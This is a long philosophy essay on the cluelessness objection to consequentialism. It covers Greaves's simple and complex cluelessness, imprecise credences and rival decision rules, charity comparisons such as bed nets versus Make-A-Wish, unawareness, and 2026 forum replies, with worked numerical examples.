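### Might consequentialism be true but useless?

Some consequentialists accept that nobody knows which acts are right but deny that this counts against their theory. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world. A realist believes that the way the world is does not depend on what anybody thinks about it. A sceptic replies that, for all the realist can tell, an evil demon is producing all his experiences. Few people give up realism for this reason, and Dorsey argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than the demon should trouble realists.

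The comparison supports the claim that a theory can be true even if people can't find out what follows from it. It is less reassuring to somebody who has to act. We ignore the demon because nothing suggests it exists, but the biology of conception gives us excellent reason to believe that our acts have large hidden effects.

In *The Cluelessness Objection*, Richard Yetter Chappell also denies that a moral theory must be able to guide us. He imagines someone who must pull a lever left or right. She knows that the fate of the world depends on the lever's position, but has no idea which way to pull it. It would be very odd for her to conclude that the fate of the world doesn't matter. Chappell thinks Lenman's argument invites the same mistake, because it infers what is worth caring about from what we can find out.

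Slater (2026), in *The Journal of Ethics*, considers a consequentialist who accepts widespread ignorance. He adds that Lenman's argument does not affect "closed scenarios", cases whose description rules out massive ramification. Suppose a comet will destroy all life in an hour whatever anybody does, and a nurse has one dose of morphine for two dying patients, one of them in much worse pain. A consequentialist can say that this patient should have the morphine, and no long-run consequences could change that verdict. If such cases are possible, consequentialism does yield some moral judgments that people can make, and critics can test the theory against those judgments. But the doctor with the appendix patient is not in a closed scenario, and Slater himself doubts that many people will find either response satisfying.

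Neither response deals with the step about Hitler, where Lenman objects that we know Hitler acted wrongly but could not know it if actual consequences settled the matter. Dorsey's comparison could even help Lenman here. Most people are more certain that they have hands than of any premise in the sceptic's argument, and they are similarly more certain that the Holocaust was wrong than that consequentialism is true. A consequentialist who accepts general ignorance has to accept that we don't know the Holocaust was wrong, and I doubt many would do so on reflection.

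A better reply is to judge acts by expected value. Lenman objects that a consequentialist's only reason for following expected value could be that it produces the best actual results, and that nobody can know whether it does. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout suggests that a consequentialist may have other grounds for making expected value the criterion of rightness, since morality may be more about what a person could reasonably expect than about what actually happens. Chappell adds that expected value is not a method for making the best result likely. A 10 per cent chance of saving a million people is worth more than saving one person for certain, even though it turns out worse nine times in ten.

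### Mirror-image stories

A hidden effect, however large, matters to a comparison of two acts' expected value only if it is more likely to follow from one act than from the other. Greaves argues that in many cases the evidence gives no more reason to expect the long-run effects to favour one act than the other. She calls our ignorance of long-run effects in these cases simple cluelessness.

Take two distant histories, $E_1$ and $E_2$, with values $v_1$ and $v_2$. Let $p$ be the agent's credence that helping the old lady would lead to $E_1$ and walking past would lead to $E_2$. Let $q$ be her credence that it would be the other way round. Between them, the two possibilities add this much to the expected advantage of helping:

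$$p(v_1 - v_2) + q(v_2 - v_1) = (p - q)(v_1 - v_2)$$

If $p = q$, the contribution is exactly zero, however much the histories differ in value. Greaves thinks the agent should have equal credences here. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is a matching, equally plausible story in which walking past does. If this holds for every hidden effect, the foreseeable effects alone determine which act has the higher expected value.

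If $p$ and $q$ were only nearly equal, the hidden consequences could still swamp the visible ones. If $v_1$ exceeds $v_2$ by a billion units and $p$ exceeds $q$ by one in a million, the hidden consequences contribute 1,000 units, far more than a visible benefit of one unit. So it matters a great deal whether anything justifies setting $p$ equal to $q$.

The usual justification is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them over the others. Lenman rejects the principle, as many philosophers of probability do, because it gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Greaves illustrates the problem with a book about to come off a shelf. With no evidence about the colours of the covers, "red" and "not red" seem to have a probability of 1/2 each. But if the possibilities are red, blue,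 green and so on through $n$ colours, the probability of red is only $1/n$. A similar problem arises with quantities such as speed. Suppose that a van took between one and two minutes to drive a kilometre, and so went at between 30 and 60 kilometres an hour. The probability that it took less than 90 seconds is 1/2 if all times are equally likely, but 2/3 if all speeds are equally likely.

Greaves replies that these paradoxes refute only the unrestricted principle. Some restricted version must be right, because everybody relies on one. Someone who knows only that a coin is about to be tossed should be 50 per cent confident of heads. Doctors who interpret medical trials often need prior credences, and they usually start with ones that favour no hypothesis. Somebody who refused all such reasoning would have no grounds for trusting a doctor's interpretation of a test result. Greaves concedes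 that nobody yet knows how to state the restriction.

The medical example helps less than it seems to. As evidence from a trial accumulates, the starting credences usually matter less and less, so choosing them badly does little harm. No evidence about how the old lady affects the thirtieth century will arrive in time for the decision, so any judgment about those effects rests entirely on the starting credences. The matching stories are more convincing. In the book example, "red" and "not red" are not alike, so nobody can say how finely to divide each of them. But swapping the two acts turns any division of the story about helping into an equally good division of the story about walking past. A person who gave one story a credence of 0.9 and its twin 0.1 could give no reason for the difference.

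Chappell thinks no principle is necessary, because if we have no idea what the invisible effects are, they give us no reason to prefer any option. On this view, saving a child has an expected value of one life saved until somebody shows that another estimate is better. But leaving a term out of a sum has the same effect as setting it to zero, and a critic can fairly ask why zero is the right number. We can justify zero with the mirror-image stories, but not by appealing to the burden of proof.

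These replies answer Lenman's objection only where the two acts are alike in what they might lead to. Greaves thinks this fails when there are reasons on both sides about the long run, as there may be when an act enlarges the population. A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that her distinction between the two sorts of case does not hold up and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. At the least, many acts seem to belong to both. For example, when a surgeon gives a patient forty more years of life and leaves the hospital ten minutes late, the delay's effect on which children are conceived is symmetrical, but the effects of the patient's extra years may not be.

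### An edge of four in ten million

Suppose the symmetry does hold. An act is visibly better than its alternative by one unit, and it also makes a trillion hidden differences of one unit each, at random. Their sum, $D$, very nearly follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of one million. The probability that the act turns out better overall is then

$$P(1 + D > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right) \approx 0.5000004$$

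where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $x$. The act's expected advantage is $1 + 0 = 1$, exactly what it would be if there were no hidden effects at all.

If ten million people faced such a choice in ten million separate worlds and all took the visibly better option, about 5,000,004 would do better than if they had taken the other. Lenman thinks that a reason like this is extremely weak for a consequentialist, because so much more is at stake in the consequences nobody can see. The MIT handout replies that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. Chappell likewise judges the visible benefit by its own size, not by its share of everything at stake.

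I think they are right about what the agent should do. If she tossed a coin instead, she would give up half a unit of expected value and gain nothing. Even if she wanted only to maximize her chance of choosing the act that turns out best, she would still choose the visibly better one. The tiny probability does show that she should have almost no confidence that things will turn out better because of her choice, but it gives her no reason to prefer the other option.

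Lenman also thinks it sophistry to give an expected value of zero both to effects we know to be negligible and to effects we know to be massive but cannot predict. Chappell agrees that the two cases differ, but says the difference belongs in our attitudes: in the second case we should feel much more torn and badly want more information. A perfect forecast of the hidden difference between two acts is worth nothing if we know that difference to be zero, but about 400,000 units on average if its standard deviation is one million, because the agent could then choose whichever act would turn out better. So the difference between knowledge and ignorance does affect the expected value of finding out more, though not the choice between the two acts.

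### Many acts instead of one

Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that Lenman is too pessimistic. We know little about the consequences of a single act, but we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and so to recommend strategies based on them. A strategy might be a rule, a character trait or a direct attempt to maximize expected value.

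The law of large numbers, on which Burch-Brown draws, implies that the average of many independent events with the same expected value is very likely to be close to that value. A visible benefit of one unit per act would therefore eventually emerge from the noise. With a standard deviation of one million for each act, it takes a while:

| Number of acts | Visible benefit | Standard deviation of the hidden total | Probability that the total is positive |
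|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 million | 0.5000004 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.5004 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.84 |
| 4 trillion | 4 trillion | 2 trillion | 0.98 |

A trillion acts is about 125 for each person now alive. So a policy that everyone followed could be quite likely to do good, even though no single person's acts would be.

This relies on two assumptions that may not hold for the far future. The first is that the hidden effects of different acts are largely independent, but these effects all unfold in one history and constantly interfere with one another. The second is that they average zero. Repetition brings the average close to its expected value, but it doesn't make that value zero, and people can't observe the distant results to check. If every act of a certain kind has a slight hidden tendency to do harm, a trillion of them will almost certainly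 do harm. Burch-Brown acknowledges the related difficulty that the law applies only where it makes sense to reason as if events had an underlying probability distribution. This works for dice and for the climate, where countless small influences cancel out, but she says it is hard to specify in general when they do.

She also doubts a reply by the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggests that cluelessness undermines only small acts. Large acts may have correspondingly large hidden effects. An act that is visibly better by 1,000 units is no more likely to turn out well than one that is better by 1 unit if the standard deviation of its hidden effects is also 1,000 times larger. The chance improves only if the hidden effects grow more slowly than the visible ones.

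### When there is no expected value

So far the hidden difference has had an expected value, namely zero. Some probability distributions have none. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve, but its tails thin out so slowly that extreme values remain fairly common. For a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, the positive values contribute

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{\pi(1 + x^2)}\,dx = \infty$$

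to the expected value, and the negative values contribute minus infinity. Infinity minus infinity has no definite answer. It's tempting to say that the two sides cancel because the curve is symmetrical, but different ways of adding them up give different results. Adding one unit of visible benefit doesn't help, since an undefined quantity plus one is still undefined. Repetition doesn't help either, because the average of a trillion independent draws from a Cauchy distribution is exactly as spread out as a single draw.

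If the value of the future has upper and lower limits, as in Shiller's estimate, its expected value exists. But an agent may not be certain of any limit, and may give slowly shrinking credences to ever better or ever worse futures.

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposes a way of choosing that doesn't require expected values. He is mainly concerned with tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but the proposal suits this problem too. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays one dollar if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays two dollars if it lands tails. The second ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, but it dominates the first because it is just as likely to pay at least one dollar and more likely to pay two. Almost no decision theorist thinks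 it rational to choose a dominated option.

Tarsney divides the outcome of a choice into a simple payoff, which comes from the option itself, and a background payoff, which is the value of everything else. For a person choosing a pension fund, the background payoff is her other wealth at 65. If the background payoff has a Cauchy distribution, an act that adds one unit to it raises the probability of reaching every level of value. That act therefore stochastically dominates the alternative, even though neither option has an expected value.

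The method also covers risky acts. Suppose an act will save two people or kill one, with equal probability. It dominates doing nothing if the background is sufficiently uncertain, though not when considered alone, since doing nothing is certain to avoid a death. For any threshold of total value, the act raises the total to the threshold if it succeeds and the background falls short by up to two units. It lowers the total below the threshold if it fails and the background exceeds the threshold by less than one unit. If the background is widely spread, the first case is more likely than the second at every threshold. Tarsney calculates an example in which the agent is 95 per cent sure that the background lies within 500 lives of zero. An act that kills one person with probability 0.5 and saves two with probability $p$ has a higher expected value than doing nothing if $p$ is above 0.25, and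 dominates it if $p$ is above about 0.2523. Dominance is much harder to achieve when an option's advantage rests on a tiny chance of a huge payoff, so Tarsney's agents may decline such gambles.

Tarsney assumes that the background payoff is probabilistically independent of the choice. Lenman's invisible consequences may not violate this assumption, even though they are by definition results of the choice. Two acts can lead to completely different histories while the agent's credences about the value of those histories are the same for both. Dominance compares only the credences, so if those credences match, the visibly better act still dominates.

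But the whole spread of credences must match, not just the middle. Suppose helping is visibly better than walking past by one unit, and the hidden value of each act follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The standard deviation is 1,000,000 for walking past and 1,000,001 for helping. Helping still has an expected advantage of one unit, but it no longer dominates, because for any total value below minus one million, helping is slightly less likely than walking past to exceed it. An agent who relies on dominance therefore needs an even more exact symmetry than one who relies on expected value. Perhaps a few seconds' delay on a pavement is that symmetrical, but a decision that leaves one more person alive for forty years almost certainly isn't.

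## What does Greaves say happens when evidence about the long run conflicts?

When a doctor operates on a man of thirty and saves his life, the world has one more person in it for about forty years, and perhaps his descendants after that. Some people argue that a larger population does harm in the long run, and others that it does good. We can't cancel these arguments out by telling a mirror-image story about sending him home, because only operating keeps an extra person alive. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves calls this kind of ignorance complex cluelessness. She thinks that it, unlike simple cluelessness, is a problem for agents who follow expected value.

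An agent choosing between two acts is in this position if three conditions hold:

1. She has some reason to think that the effects she can't confidently predict will tend to be much better if she does the first act.
2. She has some reason to think that they will tend to be much better if she does the second.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

### A life saved and a population changed

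Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators rank it highly, comparing its costs mainly with the deaths it prevents among children under five. In slides for a talk, Greaves uses a figure of $3,000 per child saved, or about $50 per year of healthy life if each child gains 60 years. She thinks the effects on everyone else almost certainly amount to more than those 60 years, but that nobody knows whether they are good or bad.

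The most obvious of these effects is on population. A child who survives adds one person for several decades and may have children, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, a working paper that *The Philosophical Quarterly* published in 2021, notes that many studies find that falling birth rates offset the lives saved, while others find that births fall by less than one for each death prevented. Even if demographers settled this, it would still be unclear whether a larger population is good. More people put more strain on wildlife and resources, but they also produce more inventions. Philosophers also disagree about whether an extra happy life is good in itself, and demographic data can't resolve that question.

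Greaves also mentions a political worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments provide less and citizens stop demanding more. Mogensen adds the risk of human extinction. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, a change in the risk of one in ten thousand trillion matters as much as one life, and nobody knows whether a bed net raises or lowers the risk by that much.

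### Why not call it fifty-fifty?

There seems to be a symmetry here as well, since the donor has some reasons on each side. If she could apply the principle of indifference, she would give each side a probability of one half. Greaves replies that the symmetry disappears once we look at the reasons themselves. Swapping the names in the argument that more people will exhaust the farmland does not produce the argument that more people will invent better farming. And no plausible principle requires equal credences whenever the arguments are inconclusive. A historian with inconclusive evidence that a letter is forged might reasonably be 30 or 80 per cent confident that it is.

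Elaine Lok-Lam Yim's *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that simple and complex cases are really distinct. One reason to doubt the distinction is that two real acts are hardly ever perfectly symmetrical. Helping the old lady delays some strangers by a few seconds, but it may also encourage somebody who sees it to be kind. A kinder society may be better in the long run, or it may be easier for a tyrant to exploit. The case seemed simple only because nobody had looked for such reasons.

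Greaves could reply that the distinction applies to effects rather than whole acts. This reply keeps the distinction but makes it less useful, because agents choose between whole acts, and one asymmetrical effect is enough to make a choice complex.

Greaves says that cases meeting her three conditions are everywhere, including going to war, choosing a degree, having children and giving up caffeine. Most people make such choices somewhat arbitrarily and don't worry much about it. She concludes that either donors are wrong to be so troubled by their uncertainty about charities, or her three conditions don't explain what troubles them. But being comfortable with an arbitrary choice doesn't show that it is the best in expectation.

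### The charity case

Greaves suggests that when the evidence doesn't favour one probability over others, a rational agent should have an imprecise credence, a belief state represented by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The charity case illustrates the consequences with simple numbers.

A donation does 10 units of good in the near term, for certain. In the long run it does another 1,000 units of good with probability $p$, and 1,000 units of harm otherwise. Keeping the money has a value of 0. The expected value of giving is

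$$10 + 1000p - 1000(1-p) = 2000p - 990$$

The evidence allows any value of $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Probability $p$ | Expected value of giving | Expected value if the near-term gain is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −190 | −189 |
| 0.49 | −10 | −9 |
| 0.5 | +10 | +11 |
| 0.6 | +210 | +211 |

Giving is better if $p$ is above 0.495 and worse if it is below, and the evidence allows both, so the comparison is indeterminate. It is not a tie, because adding 1 to the near-term gain would break a tie, but here it only moves the range to between −189 and +211, which still includes both losses and gains. The near-term gain would have to exceed 200 for giving to be better on every probability the evidence allows.

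This representation covers only the donor's uncertainty about the direction of the long-run effect. She is also unsure about its size and about moral claims such as "an extra happy life is good in itself", to which a fuller version would need to assign probabilities. But two outcomes and one unknown probability are enough to show that the instruction to maximize expected value no longer determines which act to choose.

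### Choosing with a set of probabilities

The donor still has to give or keep the money, so she needs a rule that works with a set of probabilities. Mogensen favors the maximality rule. Under this rule, an agent prefers one option to another only if the first has the higher expected value on every probability in the set, and she may choose any option unless she prefers another to it. In the charity case, the donor may give or keep the money. Mogensen likes the rule because it doesn't require a preference where the evidence supports none.

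Maximality can lead an agent to turn down a guaranteed profit. Mogensen describes a problem from Adam Elga in which someone offers an agent two bets in a row. The first pays $15 if a certain claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the agent's credence in the claim ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, for example, each bet taken alone has an expected value between −$2.50 and +$7.50. Maximality therefore permits her to refuse the first and then the second. A defender of maximality who calls her irrational must say that two rational choices can make up an irrational sequence.

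Another difficulty, which Vinding (2026) raises in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, is that a single outlying probability can block a preference that all the others support. Suppose that in the charity case $p$ could be anything from 0.494 to 0.9. The expected value of giving then runs from −2 to +810, so maximality leaves the comparison indeterminate. If slight new evidence raises the lower limit to 0.496, the range begins at +2 and the donor must give. Vinding finds it implausible that so small a change should matter so much when all the earlier evidence for giving made no difference.

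A more permissive-sounding alternative is what Mogensen calls the liberal rule, under which an agent may choose an option if it has the highest expected value on at least one probability. With two options this gives the same verdict as maximality. To see the difference, add a second charity that pays for family planning. It has the same near-term gain of 10 and exactly the opposite long-run effect, so its expected value is

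$$10 - 1000p + 1000(1-p) = 1010 - 2000p$$

This runs from +210 when $p$ is 0.4 to −190 when $p$ is 0.6. Whatever $p$ is, at least one of the charities has an expected value of 10 or more, so keeping the money is never the best option and the liberal rule forbids it. Under maximality the donor may still keep the money, because neither charity is better than keeping it for every value of $p$.

That seems to favour the liberal rule, but the rule has an odd consequence. The donor may keep the money if either charity is available alone, but not if both are. Mogensen also cites a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense in terms of expected winnings only if there are fewer than 30 black balls, and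 the second only if there are more than 30. No single probability supports both preferences, so they fit badly with the liberal rule. Yet they seem reasonable to many people, who prefer bets with known chances.

A cautious donor might instead judge each option by the lowest expected value it could have, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. Giving could have an expected value as low as −190 and keeping the money is worth 0, so she keeps the money. She would do the same if the near-term gain were 199. But she would accept both of Elga's bets if she reasoned backward from the second. Mogensen thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. He also reports that someone who chooses this way may have to pay to avoid free information.

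The worst-case rule has a less obvious problem. It depends on the total value of each option, but the charity case specifies only the difference between giving and keeping the money. Suppose the total after giving is 0 whatever $p$ is, and the total after keeping the money is $990 - 2000p$. The difference between giving and keeping is the same as before at every probability. But the worst case is now 0 for giving and −210 for keeping, so the rule requires the donor to give. Somebody who doesn't know how the rest of history depends on $p$ therefore can't tell what the rule requires. Maximality avoids this problem because it uses only the differences.

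Greaves considers two further rules. Under the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any of the agent's probability assignments, so the donor in the charity case does wrong whatever she does. Under the supervaluational rule, an act is definitely permissible if it is best on every assignment and definitely forbidden if it is best on none. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether the agent may do it.

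| Rule | Giving or keeping the money | Keeping the money when both charities are available |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Both permitted | Permitted |
| Liberal | Both permitted | Forbidden |
| Worst case (keeping worth 0) | Must keep it | Required |
| Restrictive | Both forbidden | Forbidden |
| Supervaluational | Indeterminate for both | Forbidden |

Greaves prefers the supervaluational rule because she wants to explain why donors find these choices so uncomfortable. If both acts are permitted, the donor seems no worse off than Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally good bales of hay, and people don't agonize over ties. If both acts are forbidden, the donor again has no reason to prefer one to the other. But if it is indeterminate which act is permissible, a donor who wants to do only what is permissible can't know that she has succeeded. This may explain the discomfort,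 but it doesn't tell the donor what to do.

### Bed nets or a day as Batkid

Mogensen applies maximality to the choice between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and the Against Malaria Foundation, which most people would find easy. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that an effective donor would choose the Against Malaria Foundation.

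Mogensen agrees that saving a life is better than granting a wish if all else is equal, but the long-run effects are not equal, and they account for nearly all of the difference in expected value. He argues that the evidence about them is poor enough for a rational agent's set of probabilities to include at least one on which Make-A-Wish does more good. If so, an impartial donor who follows maximality need not prefer the nets to the wish, or the wish to the nets. Mogensen expects the same result for other leading health charities. He doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future would do better, since nobody can observe whether they work.

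Mogensen's argument depends on the set of probabilities being wide enough, and he admits he can't prove that it should be. One proposal is that an agent's credence should cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open. James Joyce refutes this with a counterexample in which a coin comes from an urn where every coin biased towards one side has a partner equally biased towards the other. The coin's bias could be anything, but the right credence in either side is exactly one half. Nobody has found a satisfactory replacement, so Mogensen relies on intuition. The limits of 0.4 and 0.6 in the charity case also rest on intuition, and if the lower limit were 0.5, the donor would have to give.

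Mogensen is inclined to believe the usual recommendations, such as that donors should buy bed nets, but he can't find a plausible decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain the long run is.

### Settling on a number

The simplest reply is that the donor should settle on a value for $p$, by whatever means, then calculate the expected value and act on it. Greaves describes a sceptic who holds that rationality requires precise credences, even if the evidence doesn't determine them. She allows that the sceptic may be right. Mogensen calls this reply the Naive Response because it treats deep uncertainty as if it were an ordinary gamble.

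Elga's bets support the sceptic. The first bet is attractive if the probability of the claim is below 0.6, and the second if it is above 0.4, so an agent with any single probability will accept at least one and won't miss a certain profit by refusing both. But this consistency doesn't make her probability a good one. In the charity case, a donor who settles on 0.50 gives and one who settles on 0.49 keeps the money, though neither can point to evidence that the other has overlooked.

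In the slides, Greaves considers whether this arbitrariness could be the source of the discomfort. Perhaps the agent must have a precise credence, the evidence permits many, and something important depends on which one she happens to adopt. But whichever credence she adopts, the choice it leads to looks right to her given that credence. The donor with a credence of 0.50, for example, has no reason to regret giving, given that credence.

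Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, develops a more careful version of the precise view. The agent has a single credence, but further investigation could easily change it, so the value of information becomes very important. If $p$ is 0.5, giving has an expected value of 10. If the donor could first find out whether the long-run effect was good or bad, she would give only when it was good, for an expected value of $0.5 \times 1010 = 505$. The information is therefore worth 495, nearly fifty times the expected value of giving without it. Lewis thinks that questions about the deep future are extremely hard but not hopeless, and that altruists have neglected them for easier questions that matter less. The advice to investigate is sound for a donor who has time, but it helps less if she must decide today, or if she investigates and finds more arguments on both sides.

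DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, opposes the demand for a number. He thinks we should sometimes suspend judgment among all the precise answers. Our estimates of how an intervention affects the far future may be so indeterminate that we have no reason to call it good, bad, or exactly neutral in expectation.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

In the charity case, the donor at least knows what might happen. Real agents are also unaware of some possibilities, meaning they have never conceived of them. The chemists who introduced CFC refrigerants around 1930 wanted a coolant that would not poison people or catch fire. They could estimate the risk of a leak, but they could not assign a probability to CFCs destroying the ozone layer, because nobody described that possibility until the 1970s.

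An agent can allow for this by adding a catch-all outcome, "something I haven't thought of", with probability $c$ and average value $v$. Suppose the donor somehow knows that the two outcomes she has thought of are equally likely if the catch-all does not occur. The expected value of giving is then

$$10 + cv$$

If $c$ is 0.1, giving is worse than keeping the money whenever $v$ is below −100. The donor may be able to estimate $c$ from how often events have surprised people. Estimating $v$ is much harder, because she would have to value outcomes she can't describe. If $v$ could be anything from −1,000 to +1,000, the expected value of giving ranges from −90 to +110, so the comparison is indeterminate even though the effects she knows about balance exactly.

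She might set $v$ to zero by assuming that unimagined effects are as likely to be good as bad, but nobody can check that assumption, because we would have to imagine an effect to judge whether its opposite is equally plausible.

Decision theorists have also asked how an agent should change her credences when a new possibility occurs to her. Under one proposal, reverse Bayesianism, she keeps the ratios between her old credences the same. Suppose she thinks a noise in the attic is equally likely to be a mouse or a bird, and then realizes it could be a squirrel. If she gives "squirrel" a credence of one half, "mouse" and "bird" should get a quarter each. This is plausible if the new possibility gives her no evidence about mice or birds. But the proposal applies only once she has thought of the possibility, and a donor needs to know beforehand how much her unawareness should count.

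In a series of posts, DiGiovanni argues that unawareness makes cluelessness a general problem. As Vinding summarizes the argument, unawareness leaves precise comparisons of expected value unjustified and imprecise ones indeterminate, so impartial altruism would give us no reason to choose one strategy over another. There is some historical support for this, since people trying to improve the long run have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a seemingly good plan look harmful, or a seemingly harmful one look good.

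### Replies from 2026

In August 2026 an online forum for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their resources, held a week of debate on DiGiovanni's argument. The entries listed on EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) range from defences of best guesses to attacks on maximality. One of them, *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026), discusses the pragmatic reply that if the argument is right, no choice is better than any other, so we may as well assume it is wrong. DiGiovanni had anticipated this reply. He holds that an agent may have other reasons for acting, such as honesty or compassion, and should act on them if impartial reasons don't favour any option. The pragmatic reply therefore works only for someone who thinks only good consequences matter.

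Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the associated competition attracted 76 essays. First prize went to Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. His argument accepts imprecise credences and uses random choice to rule some options out. With the two charities above, suppose the donor tosses a fair coin to decide which to support. The expected value is

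$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2000p - 990) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1010 - 2000p) = 10$$

This is 10 whatever $p$ is. Tossing the coin beats keeping the money on every probability, so even under maximality the donor should no longer keep it. In general, under standard assumptions, if an option is not best on any probability, some random mixture of the others beats it on all of them. Thornley suggests eliminating such options and choosing an option that is uniquely best on at least one probability.

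This shows that imprecise credences don't make every comparison indeterminate. Thornley's test still gives little guidance, because either charity would pass it, and each has an expected value of −190 at some probability. One of the competition's judges made the same criticism in *Results*, and doubted that agents can tell which of their real options pass. The charities above are also assumed to have exactly opposite long-run effects, but real family planning programmes have uncertain side effects of their own, so a donor who mixes them with bed nets may not get a guaranteed gain.

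Vinding, who shared second prize with an essay on setting aside effects on people about whom one is clueless, proposes that preference should come in degrees. If the expected value of an act, compared with doing nothing, could be anything from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $h$, its degree of betterness is

$$D = \frac{h + l}{h - l}$$

In the charity case this is $(210 - 190)/(210 + 190) = 0.05$, a slight preference for giving. Raising the near-term gain by 1 increases it to 0.055, so small improvements affect the result. Vinding claims only that some graded measure is more plausible than maximality, not that this one is the best.

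For comparing two uncertain acts Vinding uses the midpoints of their ranges, and here a judge objected that an irrelevant addition can reverse the result. Vinding supplied an example with four probabilities:

| | Expected values on the four probabilities | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Act B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A plus a background event | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
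| B plus the same event | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

A is ahead at first, but B is ahead once we add the same background event to both. Vinding replies that the comparison may properly depend on what we expect the total outcome to be. That is hard to accept for a choice between charities, since an event the donor can't affect could then reverse which one she should support.

In the comments on Vinding's essay, DiGiovanni objects that we have no idea where the limits of the range lie, so the degrees will be as indeterminate as the preferences they replace. In the charity case, a small change in the lower limit is enough to change the result. If the lower limit for $p$ is 0.39 instead of 0.40, the expected value of giving runs from −210 to +210 and its degree of betterness falls from 0.05 to zero. If the limit is 0.38, the degree is about −0.05, and the donor should slightly prefer to keep her money.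 Vinding accepts that close cases like this may remain indeterminate, but expects a clearer answer when an agent compares the best-supported strategy with the one that looks worst. The judges reported that the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds.

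## Are Finnis, Lenman and Greaves making the same objection?

Finnis, Lenman and Greaves would all deny that the doctor can show operating to be best in the long run, but for such different reasons that a reply to one may leave the others untouched. A comparison between two options can fail in at least four ways:

- There is a fact about which option would turn out better, but nobody knows it. This is Lenman's complaint.
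- There is no fact about what the option not taken would have led to. Hájek argues for this.
- The evidence doesn't settle how probable the outcomes are, as in Greaves's cases of complex cluelessness.
- The outcomes have no common measure of value, as Finnis maintains.

Other writers have drawn parts of this distinction. Boulter, in *Can Consequences Be Right-Makers?*, lists ignorance of consequences and the incommensurability of goods as separate objections to consequentialism, and Hájek separates Lenman's problem from Greaves's. Neither discusses all four defects together or applies the two tests below to them.

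### A perfect predictor and an agreed scale

Suppose the doctor has a predictor that correctly describes everything that would follow from each option. Then suppose instead that she has no predictor, but everyone agrees on a number for the value of any given outcome.

| | Defect | With a perfect predictor | With an agreed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenman | Nobody knows the outcome | Vanishes | Remains |
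| Greaves | The evidence fixes no probability | Vanishes | Remains |
| Finnis | The outcomes share no measure | Remains | Mostly vanishes |
| Hájek | There is no fact about the untaken option | Remains | Remains |

A predictor would solve Lenman's problem because he complains only of ignorance. Richard the bandit would hear about Hitler, and about whoever would have lived in Hitler's place, before he decided whether to spare Angie. An agreed scale of value wouldn't help Richard, since he could know the value of every possible history without knowing which one he was about to start.

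Greaves's donor gets the same results. In the charity case, a predictor would tell her whether giving is worth 1,010 or −990. Adding a scale of value wouldn't help, because the case already had one and the comparison was still indeterminate. Real donors are also unsure whether an extra happy life is good in itself, which an agreed scale would settle but no forecast could.

Lenman's objection differs from Greaves's. Suppose the donor learns that her gift has an objective chance of 0.47 of doing good in the long run, and learns nothing else. The expected value of giving is then −50, so she should keep the money. This solves Greaves's problem but not Lenman's, because there is still a 47 per cent chance that giving would have turned out better.

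Hájek calls Lenman's and Greaves's problems "orthogonal". Lenman's is about events in the world, while he thinks Greaves's is about what is in the agent's head. An agent who knows her own credences can calculate what they imply, and if they are too imprecise to rank her options, she may know that too. Hájek therefore prefers the word "indeterminacy" to "cluelessness" for Greaves's problem. But "in the head" makes the problem sound more personal than it is, because if the evidence supports no single probability, anyone else with the same evidence is in the same position.

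Being able to predict consequences would not help with Finnis's problem. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a judge with superhuman powers who finds the right answer to hard cases by assessing how well each possible ruling fits existing law and how morally sound it is. In *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning*, Finnis (1990) says that a case is hard when these two criteria rank the rulings differently, and that greater powers are then no use. He compares the judge's task to looking for the novel that is both the shortest and the most romantic. Dworkin had once proposed choosing the soundest ruling among those that fit well enough. Finnis replies that to decide how much fit is enough, the judge would need to weigh fit against soundness again, and so on without end.

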